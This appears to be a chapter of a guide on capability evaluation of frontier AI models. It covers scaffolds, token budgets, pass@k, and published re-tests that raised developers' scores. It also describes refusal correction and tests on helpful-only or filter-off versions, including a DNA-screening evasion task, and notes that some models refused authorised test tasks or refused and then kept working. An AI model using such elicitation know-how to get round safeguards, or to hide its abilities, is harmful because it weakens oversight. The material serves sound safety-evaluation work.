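METR's practice has since become more routine. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set. They then run each task in a larger test set six times, about 1,000 runs in all, and check for cheating and for token budgets that were too small. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

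METR has also come to rely partly on developers' statements about things it cannot test. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR listed OpenAI's assertion that relevant capabilities "were not artificially suppressed" as a key assumption.

### What the reviewer can change

The table lists the main choices, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Each is something a real user or attacker could do, so the reviewer should go as far down the list as the attackers who worry the developer could go. Further training costs even more and needs special access.

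| Choice | Example | Who could do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Ask for a plan, or tell the model how many tokens it has left | Any user, including a novice |
| Tools | Add a debugger, web search or laboratory software | A hobbyist for free tools, a trained specialist for the rest |
| Scaffold | Have several copies of the model propose and rate each step | A competent programmer, or anyone once the code is public |
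| Reasoning effort | Use the highest setting | Anyone willing to pay for it |
| Token budget | Allow 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million | A person with tens of dollars per attempt |
| Number of attempts | Run each task ten times | An attacker who can afford to fail unnoticed |
| Selection among attempts | Test every answer and keep the best | An attacker who can check the results, or an expert who can judge them |

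Adding a tool can matter a lot if the original test lacked an essential one, as Google's Project Naptime showed for finding software flaws. Replacing one good scaffold with another may matter much less. METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. One of METR's scaffolds, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. The other, Triframe, which METR first built for o1-preview, has copies of the model propose and rate several actions before carrying one out.

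METR found no significant difference between the scaffolds it compared. It resampled its results many times to estimate the role of chance. For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Codex may have done worse because it normally works alongside a person. In METR's automated test, GPT-5 often ended by offering further help, although there was no user to reply.

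Preliminary results on METR's tasks suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. A reviewer should therefore try at least two existing scaffolds on the development set before spending a week building a new one. METR's tasks were mostly software work, so the result may not carry over to a test that needs unusual tools. Scaffolds can also differ in price. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a comparison in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold across agent configurations.

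Reasoning effort is easy to change, but the highest setting may not give the best score. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested larger budgets in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, keeping effort high and allowing 16,000 reasoning tokens for each call to the model. They chose that figure because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, reportedly peaks there. The reviewer can compare two or three settings on the development set.

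### Larger token budgets

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far larger budgets than testers normally allow. The gains varied greatly between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (12 tasks) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
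| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The models may not have reached their limit on Terminal-Bench, where the gain was small. The budget rose by only about a third, and all six models were still improving at the end. Extra guesses account for some of the gains in the table. A model could submit up to 999 answers to a task, and McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 points when it wasn't.

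Larger budgets matter most for cyber tests. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, reported that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A run with the 50 million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500. Many amateurs could afford a single attempt, so a developer can't defend a 2-million-token limit as realistic.

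AISI's *More compute, more capability* also estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that would take a human roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, that length rises to roughly 14 hours. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small budget cuts off the hardest tasks first. A small budget can still be useful for ranking models. AISI kept the 2.5 million limit in one study because the models otherwise succeeded too often for it to estimate a task length. But results from a small budget are a poor basis for claiming that a model can't do something.

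Other tests found smaller gains from extra tokens. METR suspected that Opus 4.5 with Claude Code had too few tokens, so it raised the budget from 8 million to 32 million, but the result barely changed. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every release period it covered. These findings are compatible with AISI's if the levelling-off point depends on the task and the model. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, by running code or trying an exploit. If so, they should help less on a virology quiz than on a protein-design task in which the model can test its predictions on data.

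Reviewers often draw a curve of scores from one set of long runs by counting how many tasks the model had solved at each token count. METR (2026) points out that a model may work differently if it knows its budget in advance. Given 50 million tokens, it might spend the first 3 million exploring, but given 2 million it might go straight for the most likely solution. Cutting the long runs off at 2 million tokens would then understate the score for that budget and exaggerate the benefit of a larger one. To make a fair comparison, the reviewer has to run some tasks with the smaller limit and tell the model about it.

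### Counting several attempts

If a model has a probability p of solving a task in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 10% chance per attempt, ten attempts give 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

The reviewer has to calculate this for each task and then average the results. Suppose a model always solves one of ten tasks and never solves the other nine. Its average success rate and its pass@10 are both 10%, because repetition doesn't help with tasks it can't do. Putting the average into the formula would wrongly give 65%.

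The true p is unknown, so reviewers usually run each task n times, count the c successes and calculate the chance that a random k of those runs would include at least one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 2 successes in 20 runs, pass@10 is 76%. Putting 2/20 into the simpler formula gives 65%, because that formula underestimates pass@10 on average. Neither figure is precise for a single task. The 95% Wilson interval for p runs from about 3% to 30%, which corresponds to a pass@10 between 25% and 97%.

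A reviewer with a fixed budget can pay for more attempts or longer ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs of a tenth the length. On SWE-Bench Pro, the ten short runs did better only when the total budget reached about 23 to 30 million tokens, and the gain at 30 million was only 2.8 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the largest budget ten ways raised the score from 41.7% to 60.6%. For agent tasks, a reviewer with limited money should make each run long enough before adding more runs.

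Counting the best of several attempts is fair when an attacker can easily recognise a success and loses little by failing. Someone developing an exploit, for example, can try it a hundred times on their own copy of the software and see each time whether it worked. Pass@k is then close to the attacker's actual chance of success.

Counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds overstates the danger when the attacker can't tell which answer is right. A novice with ten different laboratory protocols, one of them correct, may need weeks to test each one. It also overstates the danger if a failed attempt alerts the defenders of a live network, since the attacker may not get a second try. The problem is worst on multiple-choice tests, where a model guessing at random among four options will pick the right one at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time.

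Attackers without a reliable check can still take a vote among the model's answers or have another model pick the best. Research that METR quotes found that the gains from these methods level off beyond several hundred samples. Gains can continue for longer when the model can see its own score. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR, usually provides such a score, and joelbkr writes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that results kept rising with more attempts.

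For a biology test, the reviewer should have the model give one final answer, after voting or selection if necessary, and score only that answer. The reviewer can also report pass@k to show how much better the model would do if an expert chose among its answers.

### Avoiding a score that is too high

A reviewer who wants to find an elicitation gap can create one by accident, most easily by adjusting the prompts on the test tasks until the score rises. Picking the best of many prompts favors lucky scores, and the repeated adjustment fits the prompts to those particular tasks.

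A reviewer can also give the model hints by changing the prompt. Suppose the reviewer reads a failed hacking run, sees that the model overlooked an old backup file, and adds "check for old backups" to the instructions. The model may now succeed, but an attacker wouldn't have known to write that. METR's guidelines allow general information that would help on every task, such as the date or how the tools work. Finding a fact that helps on only one task is part of what the test measures.

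The reviewer may also excuse real failures as spurious. METR suggests that testers call a failure caused by the model's habits spurious only if an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it. By this standard, a tester could excuse a model that stops to ask permission from a user who isn't there, but not one that picks the wrong enzyme, because only a biologist would notice that mistake.

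Separate development and test sets protect against the first two errors. Suppose a reviewer has 60 tasks and sets aside 15 for development. After a week's work on the setup, the model solves 7 of the 15 instead of 3, a gain of 27 points. The reviewer then stops changing the setup and runs the other 45 tasks both ways. The model solves 10 with the old settings and 17 with the new ones, a gain of 16 points. The reviewer should report the 16-point gain, because the larger one may partly reflect fitting to the development tasks.

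The split works only if related tasks stay in the same set. If five questions concern the same protocol, putting two of them in the development set gives away information about the other three. A reviewer with too few tasks to split can develop the methods on similar public tasks. If the reviewer looks at the test results, changes the prompt and runs the test set again, the new score is no longer an unbiased measurement, and getting one requires new tasks.

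A reviewer who splits the tasks can still excuse too many failures. To prevent this, the reviewer can write down the rules for reruns before opening the test set and let the developer inspect every rerun.

### When to stop

The reviewer can stop once a genuine success rate passes the threshold. Otherwise, they need some way to tell whether more effort would help.

For token budgets, McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast the score is still rising at the end:

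growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget)/log₁₀(2)

This gives the gain in points for a tenfold larger budget. If a model scores 37% at 25 million tokens and 40% at 50 million, the growth rate is 3/0.301, or about 10 points. McFadyen and colleagues treat less than 1 point as a plateau. That is strict for a small test. With 40 tasks and five runs each, a single success in the second half of the budget adds 0.5 points to the score, which makes the growth rate about 1.7 points. By this measure, all ten models in the AISI hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens.

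A plateau shows only that more tokens don't help with that scaffold. The model may be repeating the same answer or losing track of earlier work, and a different scaffold might help it make further progress.

Irregular proposes looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose 100 attempts with a small budget cost $100 and produce 2 successes, or $50 per success. With a medium budget, they cost $350 and produce 14 successes at $25 each, and with a large budget, they cost $800 and produce 20 at $40 each. A criminal who wants the most successes for their money would choose the medium budget, while a state that cares only about success would choose the large one. A reviewer concerned about states therefore shouldn't stop at the budget with the lowest cost per success.

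AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a statistical tool for deciding how often to repeat each task. It keeps running tasks whose results are uncertain and stops when the estimates are precise or stable enough. This can save money for trying other methods, but if the scaffold is poor, the score will still be too low, however precisely it is measured.

METR's rule about the five main causes of failure is a workable minimum for prompts, tools and scaffolds. If access ends before the reviewer meets this minimum, the report should list the untried fixes and describe the score as a lower bound, as METR effectively did with o1-preview. METR also recommends having a different team try to raise the score substantially after the work is finished. If that team succeeds within a few days using well-known methods, the first team stopped too early.

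## Published re-tests that changed the score

Four published comparisons from 2024 and 2025, two on hacking and two on AI research, pair a developer's low score with a much higher score on the same test. The models are long out of date, but the cases still show how large the gap can be and how much of it comes from elicitation.

### Project Naptime

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of security tests that Meta released in April 2024 and ran on its own Llama models and several competitors. One part measures whether a model can exploit flaws in programs of about 100 lines, most of which are randomly generated so that the model can't have memorised the answers. In a buffer overflow task, the model has to supply an input that is too long for the memory set aside for it, so that the excess overwrites a neighbouring value. The model scores 0.5 for overwriting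 the value and 1.0 for replacing it with a number in the required range. In the advanced memory corruption tasks, it scores 1 if it makes the program crash and 0 if it doesn't.

Most models scored 0 on the buffer overflow tasks. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models still needed to improve a lot and were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence in their present state.

That June, Glazunov and Brand (2024) re-ran both kinds of task. They work at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in software. Meta had shown the model the whole program and required it to answer at once in a fixed format, without any reasoning. Glazunov and Brand used their own scaffold, Naptime, which let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Software checked every solution. The model had up to 20 separate attempts, each of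 up to 16 steps.

Project Zero announced that the buffer overflow score had risen from 0.05 to 1.00 and the memory corruption score from 0.24 to 0.76. Both buffer overflow scores are for GPT-4 Turbo. Meta's charts label the model GPT-4, but Meta says in a footnote that it used the Turbo version. GPT-4 Turbo originally scored 0.16 on memory corruption, however, so the 0.24 apparently belongs to another model. The table includes only GPT-4 Turbo's scores.

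| Setup for GPT-4 Turbo | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's published score | 0.05 | 0.16 | – |
| Meta's prompt, reproduced, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Meta's prompt with crash detector, 1 attempt | – | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts (with crash detector for memory corruption) | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
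| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

Glazunov and Brand closely reproduced Meta's scores before changing anything, which makes the rest of the comparison much easier to trust. On buffer overflows, most of the improvement came from the scaffold, which raised the single-attempt score from 0.02 to 0.71. Twenty attempts with Meta's prompt reached only 0.20, and every success earned half credit, which the model could get by happening to write an input of the right length.

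The memory corruption result is less impressive than the announcement suggests. Glazunov and Brand added AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program as soon as it misuses memory, so that the test would catch crashes more consistently. This doubled the single-attempt score from 0.16 to 0.32 with no change in how the model worked. They also found that several of the programs contained a function that crashed on certain unexpected characters, which gave the model a much easier way to succeed than Meta had intended. The fairest estimate of what the Naptime scaffold added is a rise from 0.32 to 0.55, measured with that function corrected, AddressSanitizer on, and 20 attempts both with and without Naptime.

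Weaker models gained less from the tools because they struggled to use them. GPT-3.5 Turbo's buffer overflow score over 20 attempts rose only from 0.19 to 0.21. Gemini 1.5 Flash was held back by Meta's prompt, which never mentioned that the program contained a flaw to exploit. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, the model's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. An attacker would tell the model this, so adding the sentence is a fair improvement rather than a hint.

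The new scores removed Meta's evidence for its safety conclusion but did not show that the conclusion was wrong. Glazunov and Brand warned that models needed to improve substantially before they could make a meaningful difference to security researchers' daily work. Every one of these tasks contains a flaw that the model can reach by typing something in, whereas much of real security research is working out where to look in a large system and what an attacker could control.

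In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (August 2024), Meta cited Naptime but tested its new Llama 3 models on the same kind of task without tools or a scaffold, leaving both for future work. In a separate test, Llama 3 models tried to attack a Windows server on their own. Meta conceded that attackers might get better results than it had by using better prompts, further training or an agent scaffold, but still judged the risk to be low. Meta already knew of a case in which basic tools had raised a score from near zero to perfect. It was also publishing Llama 3's weights, so anyone could build a scaffold for the models.

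### InterCode-CTF

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 high-school-level hacking puzzles from the practice site picoCTF. In each one, the model has to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of the 81 puzzles it tried, which suggested that the model had little ability to carry out attacks. In December, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) reported in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* that their agent had solved 81 of 85. They worked with Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities.

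They present this as a rise from 29% to 95%, but the difference is a poor measure of DeepMind's elicitation. They did not test Gemini 1.0; their agent used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning, on a different selection of puzzles. Their own GPT-4o results allow a better comparison, because they ran that model in several setups on the same 85 puzzles.

| Setup for GPT-4o | Puzzles solved (of 85) |
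|---|---|
| Original InterCode agent, 10 steps, 1 attempt | 26 |
| Original InterCode agent, 10 steps, 10 attempts | 43 |
| Improved agent, 30 steps, 5 attempts | 79 |

The original agent could see only its last five steps, with each result cut off at 500 characters. It often found the flag but ran out of steps before submitting it. Turtayev and colleagues made simple improvements. They showed the model its full history, installed the software it kept trying to use, and had it give commands in a fixed format. They also had it write down its reasoning before each command and stop once to make a plan.

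Turtayev and colleagues took their best agent, which had solved 81 puzzles, and undid one change at a time to find out which mattered most. The agent solved 73 without the fixed format, 77 with 10 steps instead of 30, and 78 when they removed either the extra software or the plan. Each of these losses is much smaller than the whole gain. They credit the written reasoning above all, but in this experiment they didn't remove it or the repeated attempts.

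The figure of 79 is probably somewhat too high as a measure of skill. The team improved its agent over several weeks and does not describe holding back any puzzles for the final measurement. Some solutions may also have been in the models' training data, since the agent occasionally submitted a flag that belonged to a different puzzle. When Turtayev and colleagues told the agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right. Seven of these took it only one or two turns, which they took as a sign that those puzzles were easy. Without those nine, the agent still solved at least 70 of the remaining 76. But this check would miss cases where a model remembered how to solve a puzzle without remembering the flag.

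Turtayev and colleagues concluded that earlier studies had not drawn out the models' full abilities and that future tests should use harder puzzles. Google already had harder tests when it published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 75 of 76 InterCode-CTF puzzles, which Google now classed as easy, and 1 of 13 in the hardest group. Google used the results on the hard puzzles to support its claim that the model could not automate whole attacks. So the re-test ended InterCode-CTF's usefulness as evidence of safety, but it did not overturn Google's conclusion. Google also noted that Gemini 1.5 Pro now did much better on these hacking tests than Google had first reported, probably because of further training and a better scaffold.

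### The RE-Bench discrepancy

METR's RE-Bench tests models on research engineering problems. The model starts from a weak solution, which scores 0, and an expert's solution scores 1. If the weak solution reaches 20 on some measure and the expert's reaches 60, a model that reaches 30 scores (30 − 20)/(60 − 20) = 0.25.

In its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported an average score of 0.2386 on modified versions of four RE-Bench tasks and called this well below human performance. The improvement over the previous model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), which many people call Sonnet 3.6, was very small and within the noise.

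METR had already tested Sonnet 3.6. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) put its score on these tasks at 0.51 when METR tested it and 0.21 when Anthropic did. He calculated both numbers himself, and his posts don't show how. If they are right, changing the tester affected the score ten times as much as changing the model.

Anthropic wrote that its scores were "not directly comparable to METR's reported scores" because of differences in infrastructure, and that it aimed to reduce these differences in future. It did not say what the differences were or whether they lowered its scores. Stein-Perlman thought weaker elicitation was the likely cause. But in an earlier post, *New website analyzing AI companies’ model evals*, he acknowledged that how METR reported its results seemed complicated and that he had not looked into it. He also noticed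 that Anthropic had run one of the tasks only four times, despite large differences between runs.

METR gives the model a total time budget for each task, such as 32 hours, splits it into many runs and counts the best one. Anthropic describes its own score as an average. The two methods could therefore produce very different scores from the same runs. The difference between METR's and Anthropic's scores is a good reason to ask Anthropic for its run-by-run results, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic elicited the model badly.

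A higher RE-Bench score would not by itself have changed Anthropic's safety conclusion. Anthropic had set no pass mark for RE-Bench below the expert's score, and in its summary it relied on a different test, the 42 hardest software problems in SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 23% of these, below the 50% threshold. Stein-Perlman objected to this test too, because Anthropic scored the model on single attempts. Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten tries, reasoning that someone could probably raise a 10% success rate much higher without difficulty. He added that someone at Anthropic he considered reasonable disagreed with his objection.

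A third result was the most worth re-testing. The model succeeded in 4 of 30 runs on a task that involved removing near-duplicates from a file, and two more successes would have brought it to the 20% threshold.

### Google DeepMind's rescoring

In spring 2025, Google ran five of the seven RE-Bench tasks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, leaving out two that needed internet access. It concluded that the model was still far from human performance and therefore could not automate AI research. According to Stein-Perlman, the first published score was about 0.15. In the version of the model card dated May 9, Google gave the score as 0.73 and explained that it had recalculated the result using METR's methodology. (Stein-Perlman gives the new score as about 0.72.)

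Google describes this as a correction to the calculation, not a new test. The calculation alone can make such a difference. In an invented example, a model tries a task 43 times for 45 minutes each, or about 32 hours in total. It makes no progress in 36 runs and scores 0.9 in the other 7, so its average score is 0.15 and its best is 0.9.

Both figures are correct. The average is what one run will probably achieve, while the best run is what a company could get by starting 43 copies and keeping the best result. This is easy on most RE-Bench tasks because the model can see its own score as it works. Google uses the average for a task that hides the score, since nobody could pick out the best run. The higher figure is more relevant to questions about automating research, as long as the reader knows how many runs it took.

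Google's safety conclusion and most of its reasoning stayed the same after the rescoring. The revised card still puts the model at roughly 10–30% of human expert performance on average, and Google still cites "poor median performance" as evidence that the model could not speed up much of the research process. But a model can do poorly on a typical run and still score 0.73 on its best, so poor median performance is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. Google later gave a better reason, which readers needed when the score changed. It had set its warning threshold for this test above human performance because the tasks are short and need little background, which makes them unusually easy for AI compared with real research.

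Differences in counting could also account for the whole gap between METR's and Anthropic's results. That gap was a factor of about two and a half, while a new way of counting multiplied Google's score by almost five.

### How widely do developers under-elicit?

Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, cited Project Naptime, the RE-Bench discrepancy and Google's rescoring to argue that developers mostly hide their elicitation, that the visible parts often look poor, and that reported results substantially, sometimes massively, understate models' true capabilities. He also said that his examples were "cherry-picked" and that public information did not allow a systematic analysis.

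His claim about developers in general goes further than his evidence. Picked examples can prove that a problem exists but not that it is common. Also, only Naptime clearly separates elicitation from other causes, by testing the same model both ways. Google changed how it counted, and nobody has published an explanation of the gap between Anthropic and METR.

His main complaint is that developers often publish results without explaining why they indicate safety. This complaint is stronger, and it doesn't depend on elicitation. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI said its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices, but didn't say how it had reached that view or what result would change it.

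The replies to his post were mixed. One commenter agreed about cyber tests and said that Claude Sonnet 4 could already find unknown software flaws, which the commenter was disclosing. The commenter added that anyone who couldn't get the model to do this lacked the skill, but gave no details that would let a reader check these claims.

Another commenter defended the developers' high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require the long-term memory or on-the-job learning that real work does. A model could therefore score very well and still be of little use to an attacker, and under-elicitation would matter much less. This is a reasonable point about the tests, but it doesn't help developers much, because they would then have to explain why a low score on the same tests is reassuring.

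Stein-Perlman wrote in a comment that he didn't know what followed from his findings. He thought good tests were better than nothing but did not expect the results to change companies' safeguards or release decisions much. He was probably too pessimistic, judging by OpenAI's stronger safeguards for GPT-6 Astra.

### What the cases have in common

All four comparisons used public tests. Outsiders could re-run CYBERSECEVAL 2 and InterCode-CTF because the tasks and code were available, and RE-Bench is also public. None of the four cases involves biology. Many of the biological tests behind today's safety conclusions are private, for good reasons, so the lack of a biological example is not evidence that those tests were run well.

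The re-tests also came too late to affect the models' release. Project Zero published its results about two months after Meta's, and Palisade published almost nine months after DeepMind. Both teams tested models that were already in use, which they could do without an invitation. Google corrected its own RE-Bench score, but only after it had made the model available.

These cases can't show how often developers' scores are too low. A team that re-runs a test and gets the same low score has much less to report, so published re-tests probably over-represent large gaps. The largest gaps also came from mistakes that are less likely now. Few developers today would prevent a model from reasoning or give it no tools on a hacking test, and METR found no significant difference between good scaffolds when it compared them in 2026. A token budget that is too small is a more likely fault in current tests,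 as AISI's work on cyber tasks suggests.

By 2026, outside reviewers were also raising objections that re-running a test could not settle. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR criticised the use of a staff survey about AI's effect on research, because METR's own studies had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

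## Testing versions without refusals and fine-tuned versions

Better tools and larger token budgets can't raise a score if the model refuses to do the task. Reviewers often see refusals in biology and cybersecurity tests, because developers train their models to decline many of the requests in them.

Some refusals come from filters, which are separate programs that read a conversation and block it if it looks dangerous. Others come from the model itself, because safety training changed its weights. A developer can easily switch off the filters for a reviewer, but that doesn't change the weights, so the model still refuses whatever it learned to refuse.

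Most tests score a refusal as a failure. If a model refuses a share r of the tasks and solves a share s of the rest, its score is (1 − r) × s. A model that refuses half the tasks and solves 60% of the others scores 30%, the same as a model that refuses none and can solve only 30%.

A capability test should show what an attacker would get if the safeguards failed. A developer could argue that it is fair to test a model with its refusals in place, since a model that won't help is no use to an attacker, but refusals are unreliable. SecureBio's BioTIER test checks whether models refuse dangerous biology prompts and answer harmless ones. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts after its first limited release, while the best models refuse over 90%.

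Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should report both a model's ability before safeguards and its behaviour with them. They had no access to models without safeguards, so they used chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals, then rewrote them as dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the mild questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Someone who had used only the dangerous versions would have greatly underestimated o1's chemistry ability. A reviewer who can't get a version without safeguards can use the same method, as long as the mild questions require the same knowledge as the dangerous ones.

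### GPT-5.5 with its filters off

In April 2026, SecureBio had a week to test two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5, for which OpenAI had turned off its biological filters. Turning off the filters was enough to prevent most refusals on question-and-answer tests. The model refused no attempts on the Virology Capabilities Test and about 5% on World Class Bio, which covers very specialised knowledge.

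GPT-5.5 refused much more often when asked to carry out tasks. SecureBio's ABLE test has nine tasks from a protein-design project, from making a plan to choosing among finished designs. GPT-5.5 often refused on most of them, and every run of the planning task contained a refusal. SecureBio ran each task at least 20 times, twice as many as for other models, but still had too few runs without refusals to conclude much. In those runs, GPT-5.5 performed about as well as other leading models.

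Many of the refusals were also incomplete. The model would decline, offer a safer-sounding alternative and then keep working, sometimes until it had solved the original task. As a result, its average score on several ABLE tasks was higher than the share of runs without a refusal. SecureBio's corrected scores left out every run that contained a refusal, including those that earned marks. A reviewer should grade what the model produced in every run and record separately whether it refused, because a run that contains a refusal can still produce a dangerous answer.

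### Counting only the answered questions

The simplest remedy is to leave refused questions out of the score, which testers call refusal correction. It requires no special access, but the same answers can fall below, on or above a developer's threshold depending on how refusals are scored. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 65% on OpenAI's 60 multiple-choice questions about making biological weapons when refusals were marked wrong, and 83.8% when they were marked right. The difference implies that it refused 18.8% of the questions. It answered 80% of the remaining questions correctly (65/81.2), which is OpenAI's threshold.

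Refusal correction is also biased, because a model doesn't refuse at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test has 60 mild questions and 40 alarming ones, and that the model refuses 30 of the alarming ones. If it can correctly answer 70% of the mild questions and 40% of the alarming ones, its true score is 58%, but its corrected score, which counts only the questions it answered, is 66%. If those rates are reversed, its true score is 52% and its corrected score is 44%. The reviewer can't tell from the answered questions whether the corrected score is too high or too low.

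The bias makes comparisons between models unreliable. On SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, only Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.5 after correction. Claude Opus 4 had refused over 90% of the test, and GPT-5.4 had refused 35%. They may be more capable than GPT-5.5, or they may have answered an easier set of questions. A fairer comparison would score two models only on the questions both answered, although those questions might still not represent the whole test.

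A reviewer can often work out whether refusals matter before asking for a version of the model that doesn't refuse. If the score stays below the threshold even when every refusal is counted as correct, refusals can't have kept the model under it. If the score is above the threshold even when every refusal is counted as wrong, the model has exceeded it despite refusing. The reviewer needs the version without refusals only when the threshold lies between these two scores. This works best on question-and-answer tests. If an agent refuses the first step of a long task, the reviewer learns nothing about how it would do on the rest, so the two scores may be too far apart to be useful.

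A model's refusal rate on the same prompts can also change over time. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57% in early November 2026. A reviewer should therefore record the date of every run, and shouldn't compare a corrected score from one month with an uncorrected score from another.

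### Helpful-only versions

Evaluators can avoid refusals by testing a helpful-only version of a model. In June 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol, called "railfree", along with the launch candidate, the version OpenAI expected to release. METR (2026) also received a helpful-only version of Sol for its software tests.

The clearest difference came on a test of evading DNA-synthesis screening, the checks that companies run on DNA orders. The launch candidate refused the task even with filters off, while the helpful-only version scored higher than any model SecureBio had previously tested. A reviewer with only the launch candidate would have had no evidence of this ability. SecureBio added that the method the model found was already known and would be inconvenient for a criminal to use, so the high score did not mean the model had found a practical attack.

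Neither the version nor the scaffold seems to have affected scores much on question-and-answer tests. SecureBio ran Sol with and without OpenAI's Codex scaffold, and Sol scored 68% on World Class Bio either way. Without Codex, it scored about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test and 60% on a similar test of molecular biology. OpenAI lists the best scores from any of SecureBio's configurations as 53.5% and 60.0%, so Codex apparently didn't raise scores on those two tests. This is unsurprising, since a scaffold for writing and running code does little to help a model answer questions about laboratory work.

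SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, published on December 2, 2026, shows why results from tests with filters off can mislead. SecureBio tested several versions built on the same checkpoint, and those versions refused very different shares of the requests in the DNA-screening test.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Filters off, first version | 2.1% |
| Filters off, updated version | 100% |
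| Full public safeguards | 100% |
| Helpful-only | 0% |

SecureBio told OpenAI that the first version hardly ever refused, and OpenAI then supplied the updated one. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request with its filters off. With refusals scored as zero, a comparison of the two models' first filters-off versions would have shown a huge apparent jump in ability from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Almost all of that jump would have come from fewer refusals, since the helpful-only versions' scores fell slightly, from 72.8% to 69.8%.

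On the Virology Capabilities Test, by contrast, all four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra had corrected scores between about 59% and 62%. A reviewer with limited access to a helpful-only version should therefore use it first on agent tasks with an openly dangerous purpose.

The reviewer also has to check the helpful-only version itself.

- **Does it still refuse?** Developers don't all mean the same thing by such labels. Bowen and colleagues complained that Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term. The reviewer should measure the refusal rate on the actual test, as SecureBio did.
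- **Does it come from the right checkpoint?** A helpful-only copy of an earlier checkpoint may be less able than the released model for reasons unrelated to refusals.
- **Did removing the refusals do any damage?** Harmless tasks can show this, because the released model attempts them too. On a test of rebuilding published biology software, Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance and its helpful-only version 85%, so there was no sign of damage. On OpenAI's SHP2 mutation test, however, the helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

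That last result could be chance, but it means a reviewer can't assume that the helpful-only version always scores higher. The safest approach is to run both versions enough times to rule out chance, then use the higher score on each test.

SecureBio's published principles commit it to requesting models without filters or safety training, stating which versions it had, and saying publicly when its access was insufficient. Other reviewers should do the same, because readers can't interpret a low score without knowing which version was tested.

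### Fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b

A helpful-only version shows what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Fine-tuning can also make the model better at the task. This additional training matters most for open-weight models, since anyone can download the weights and train them further.

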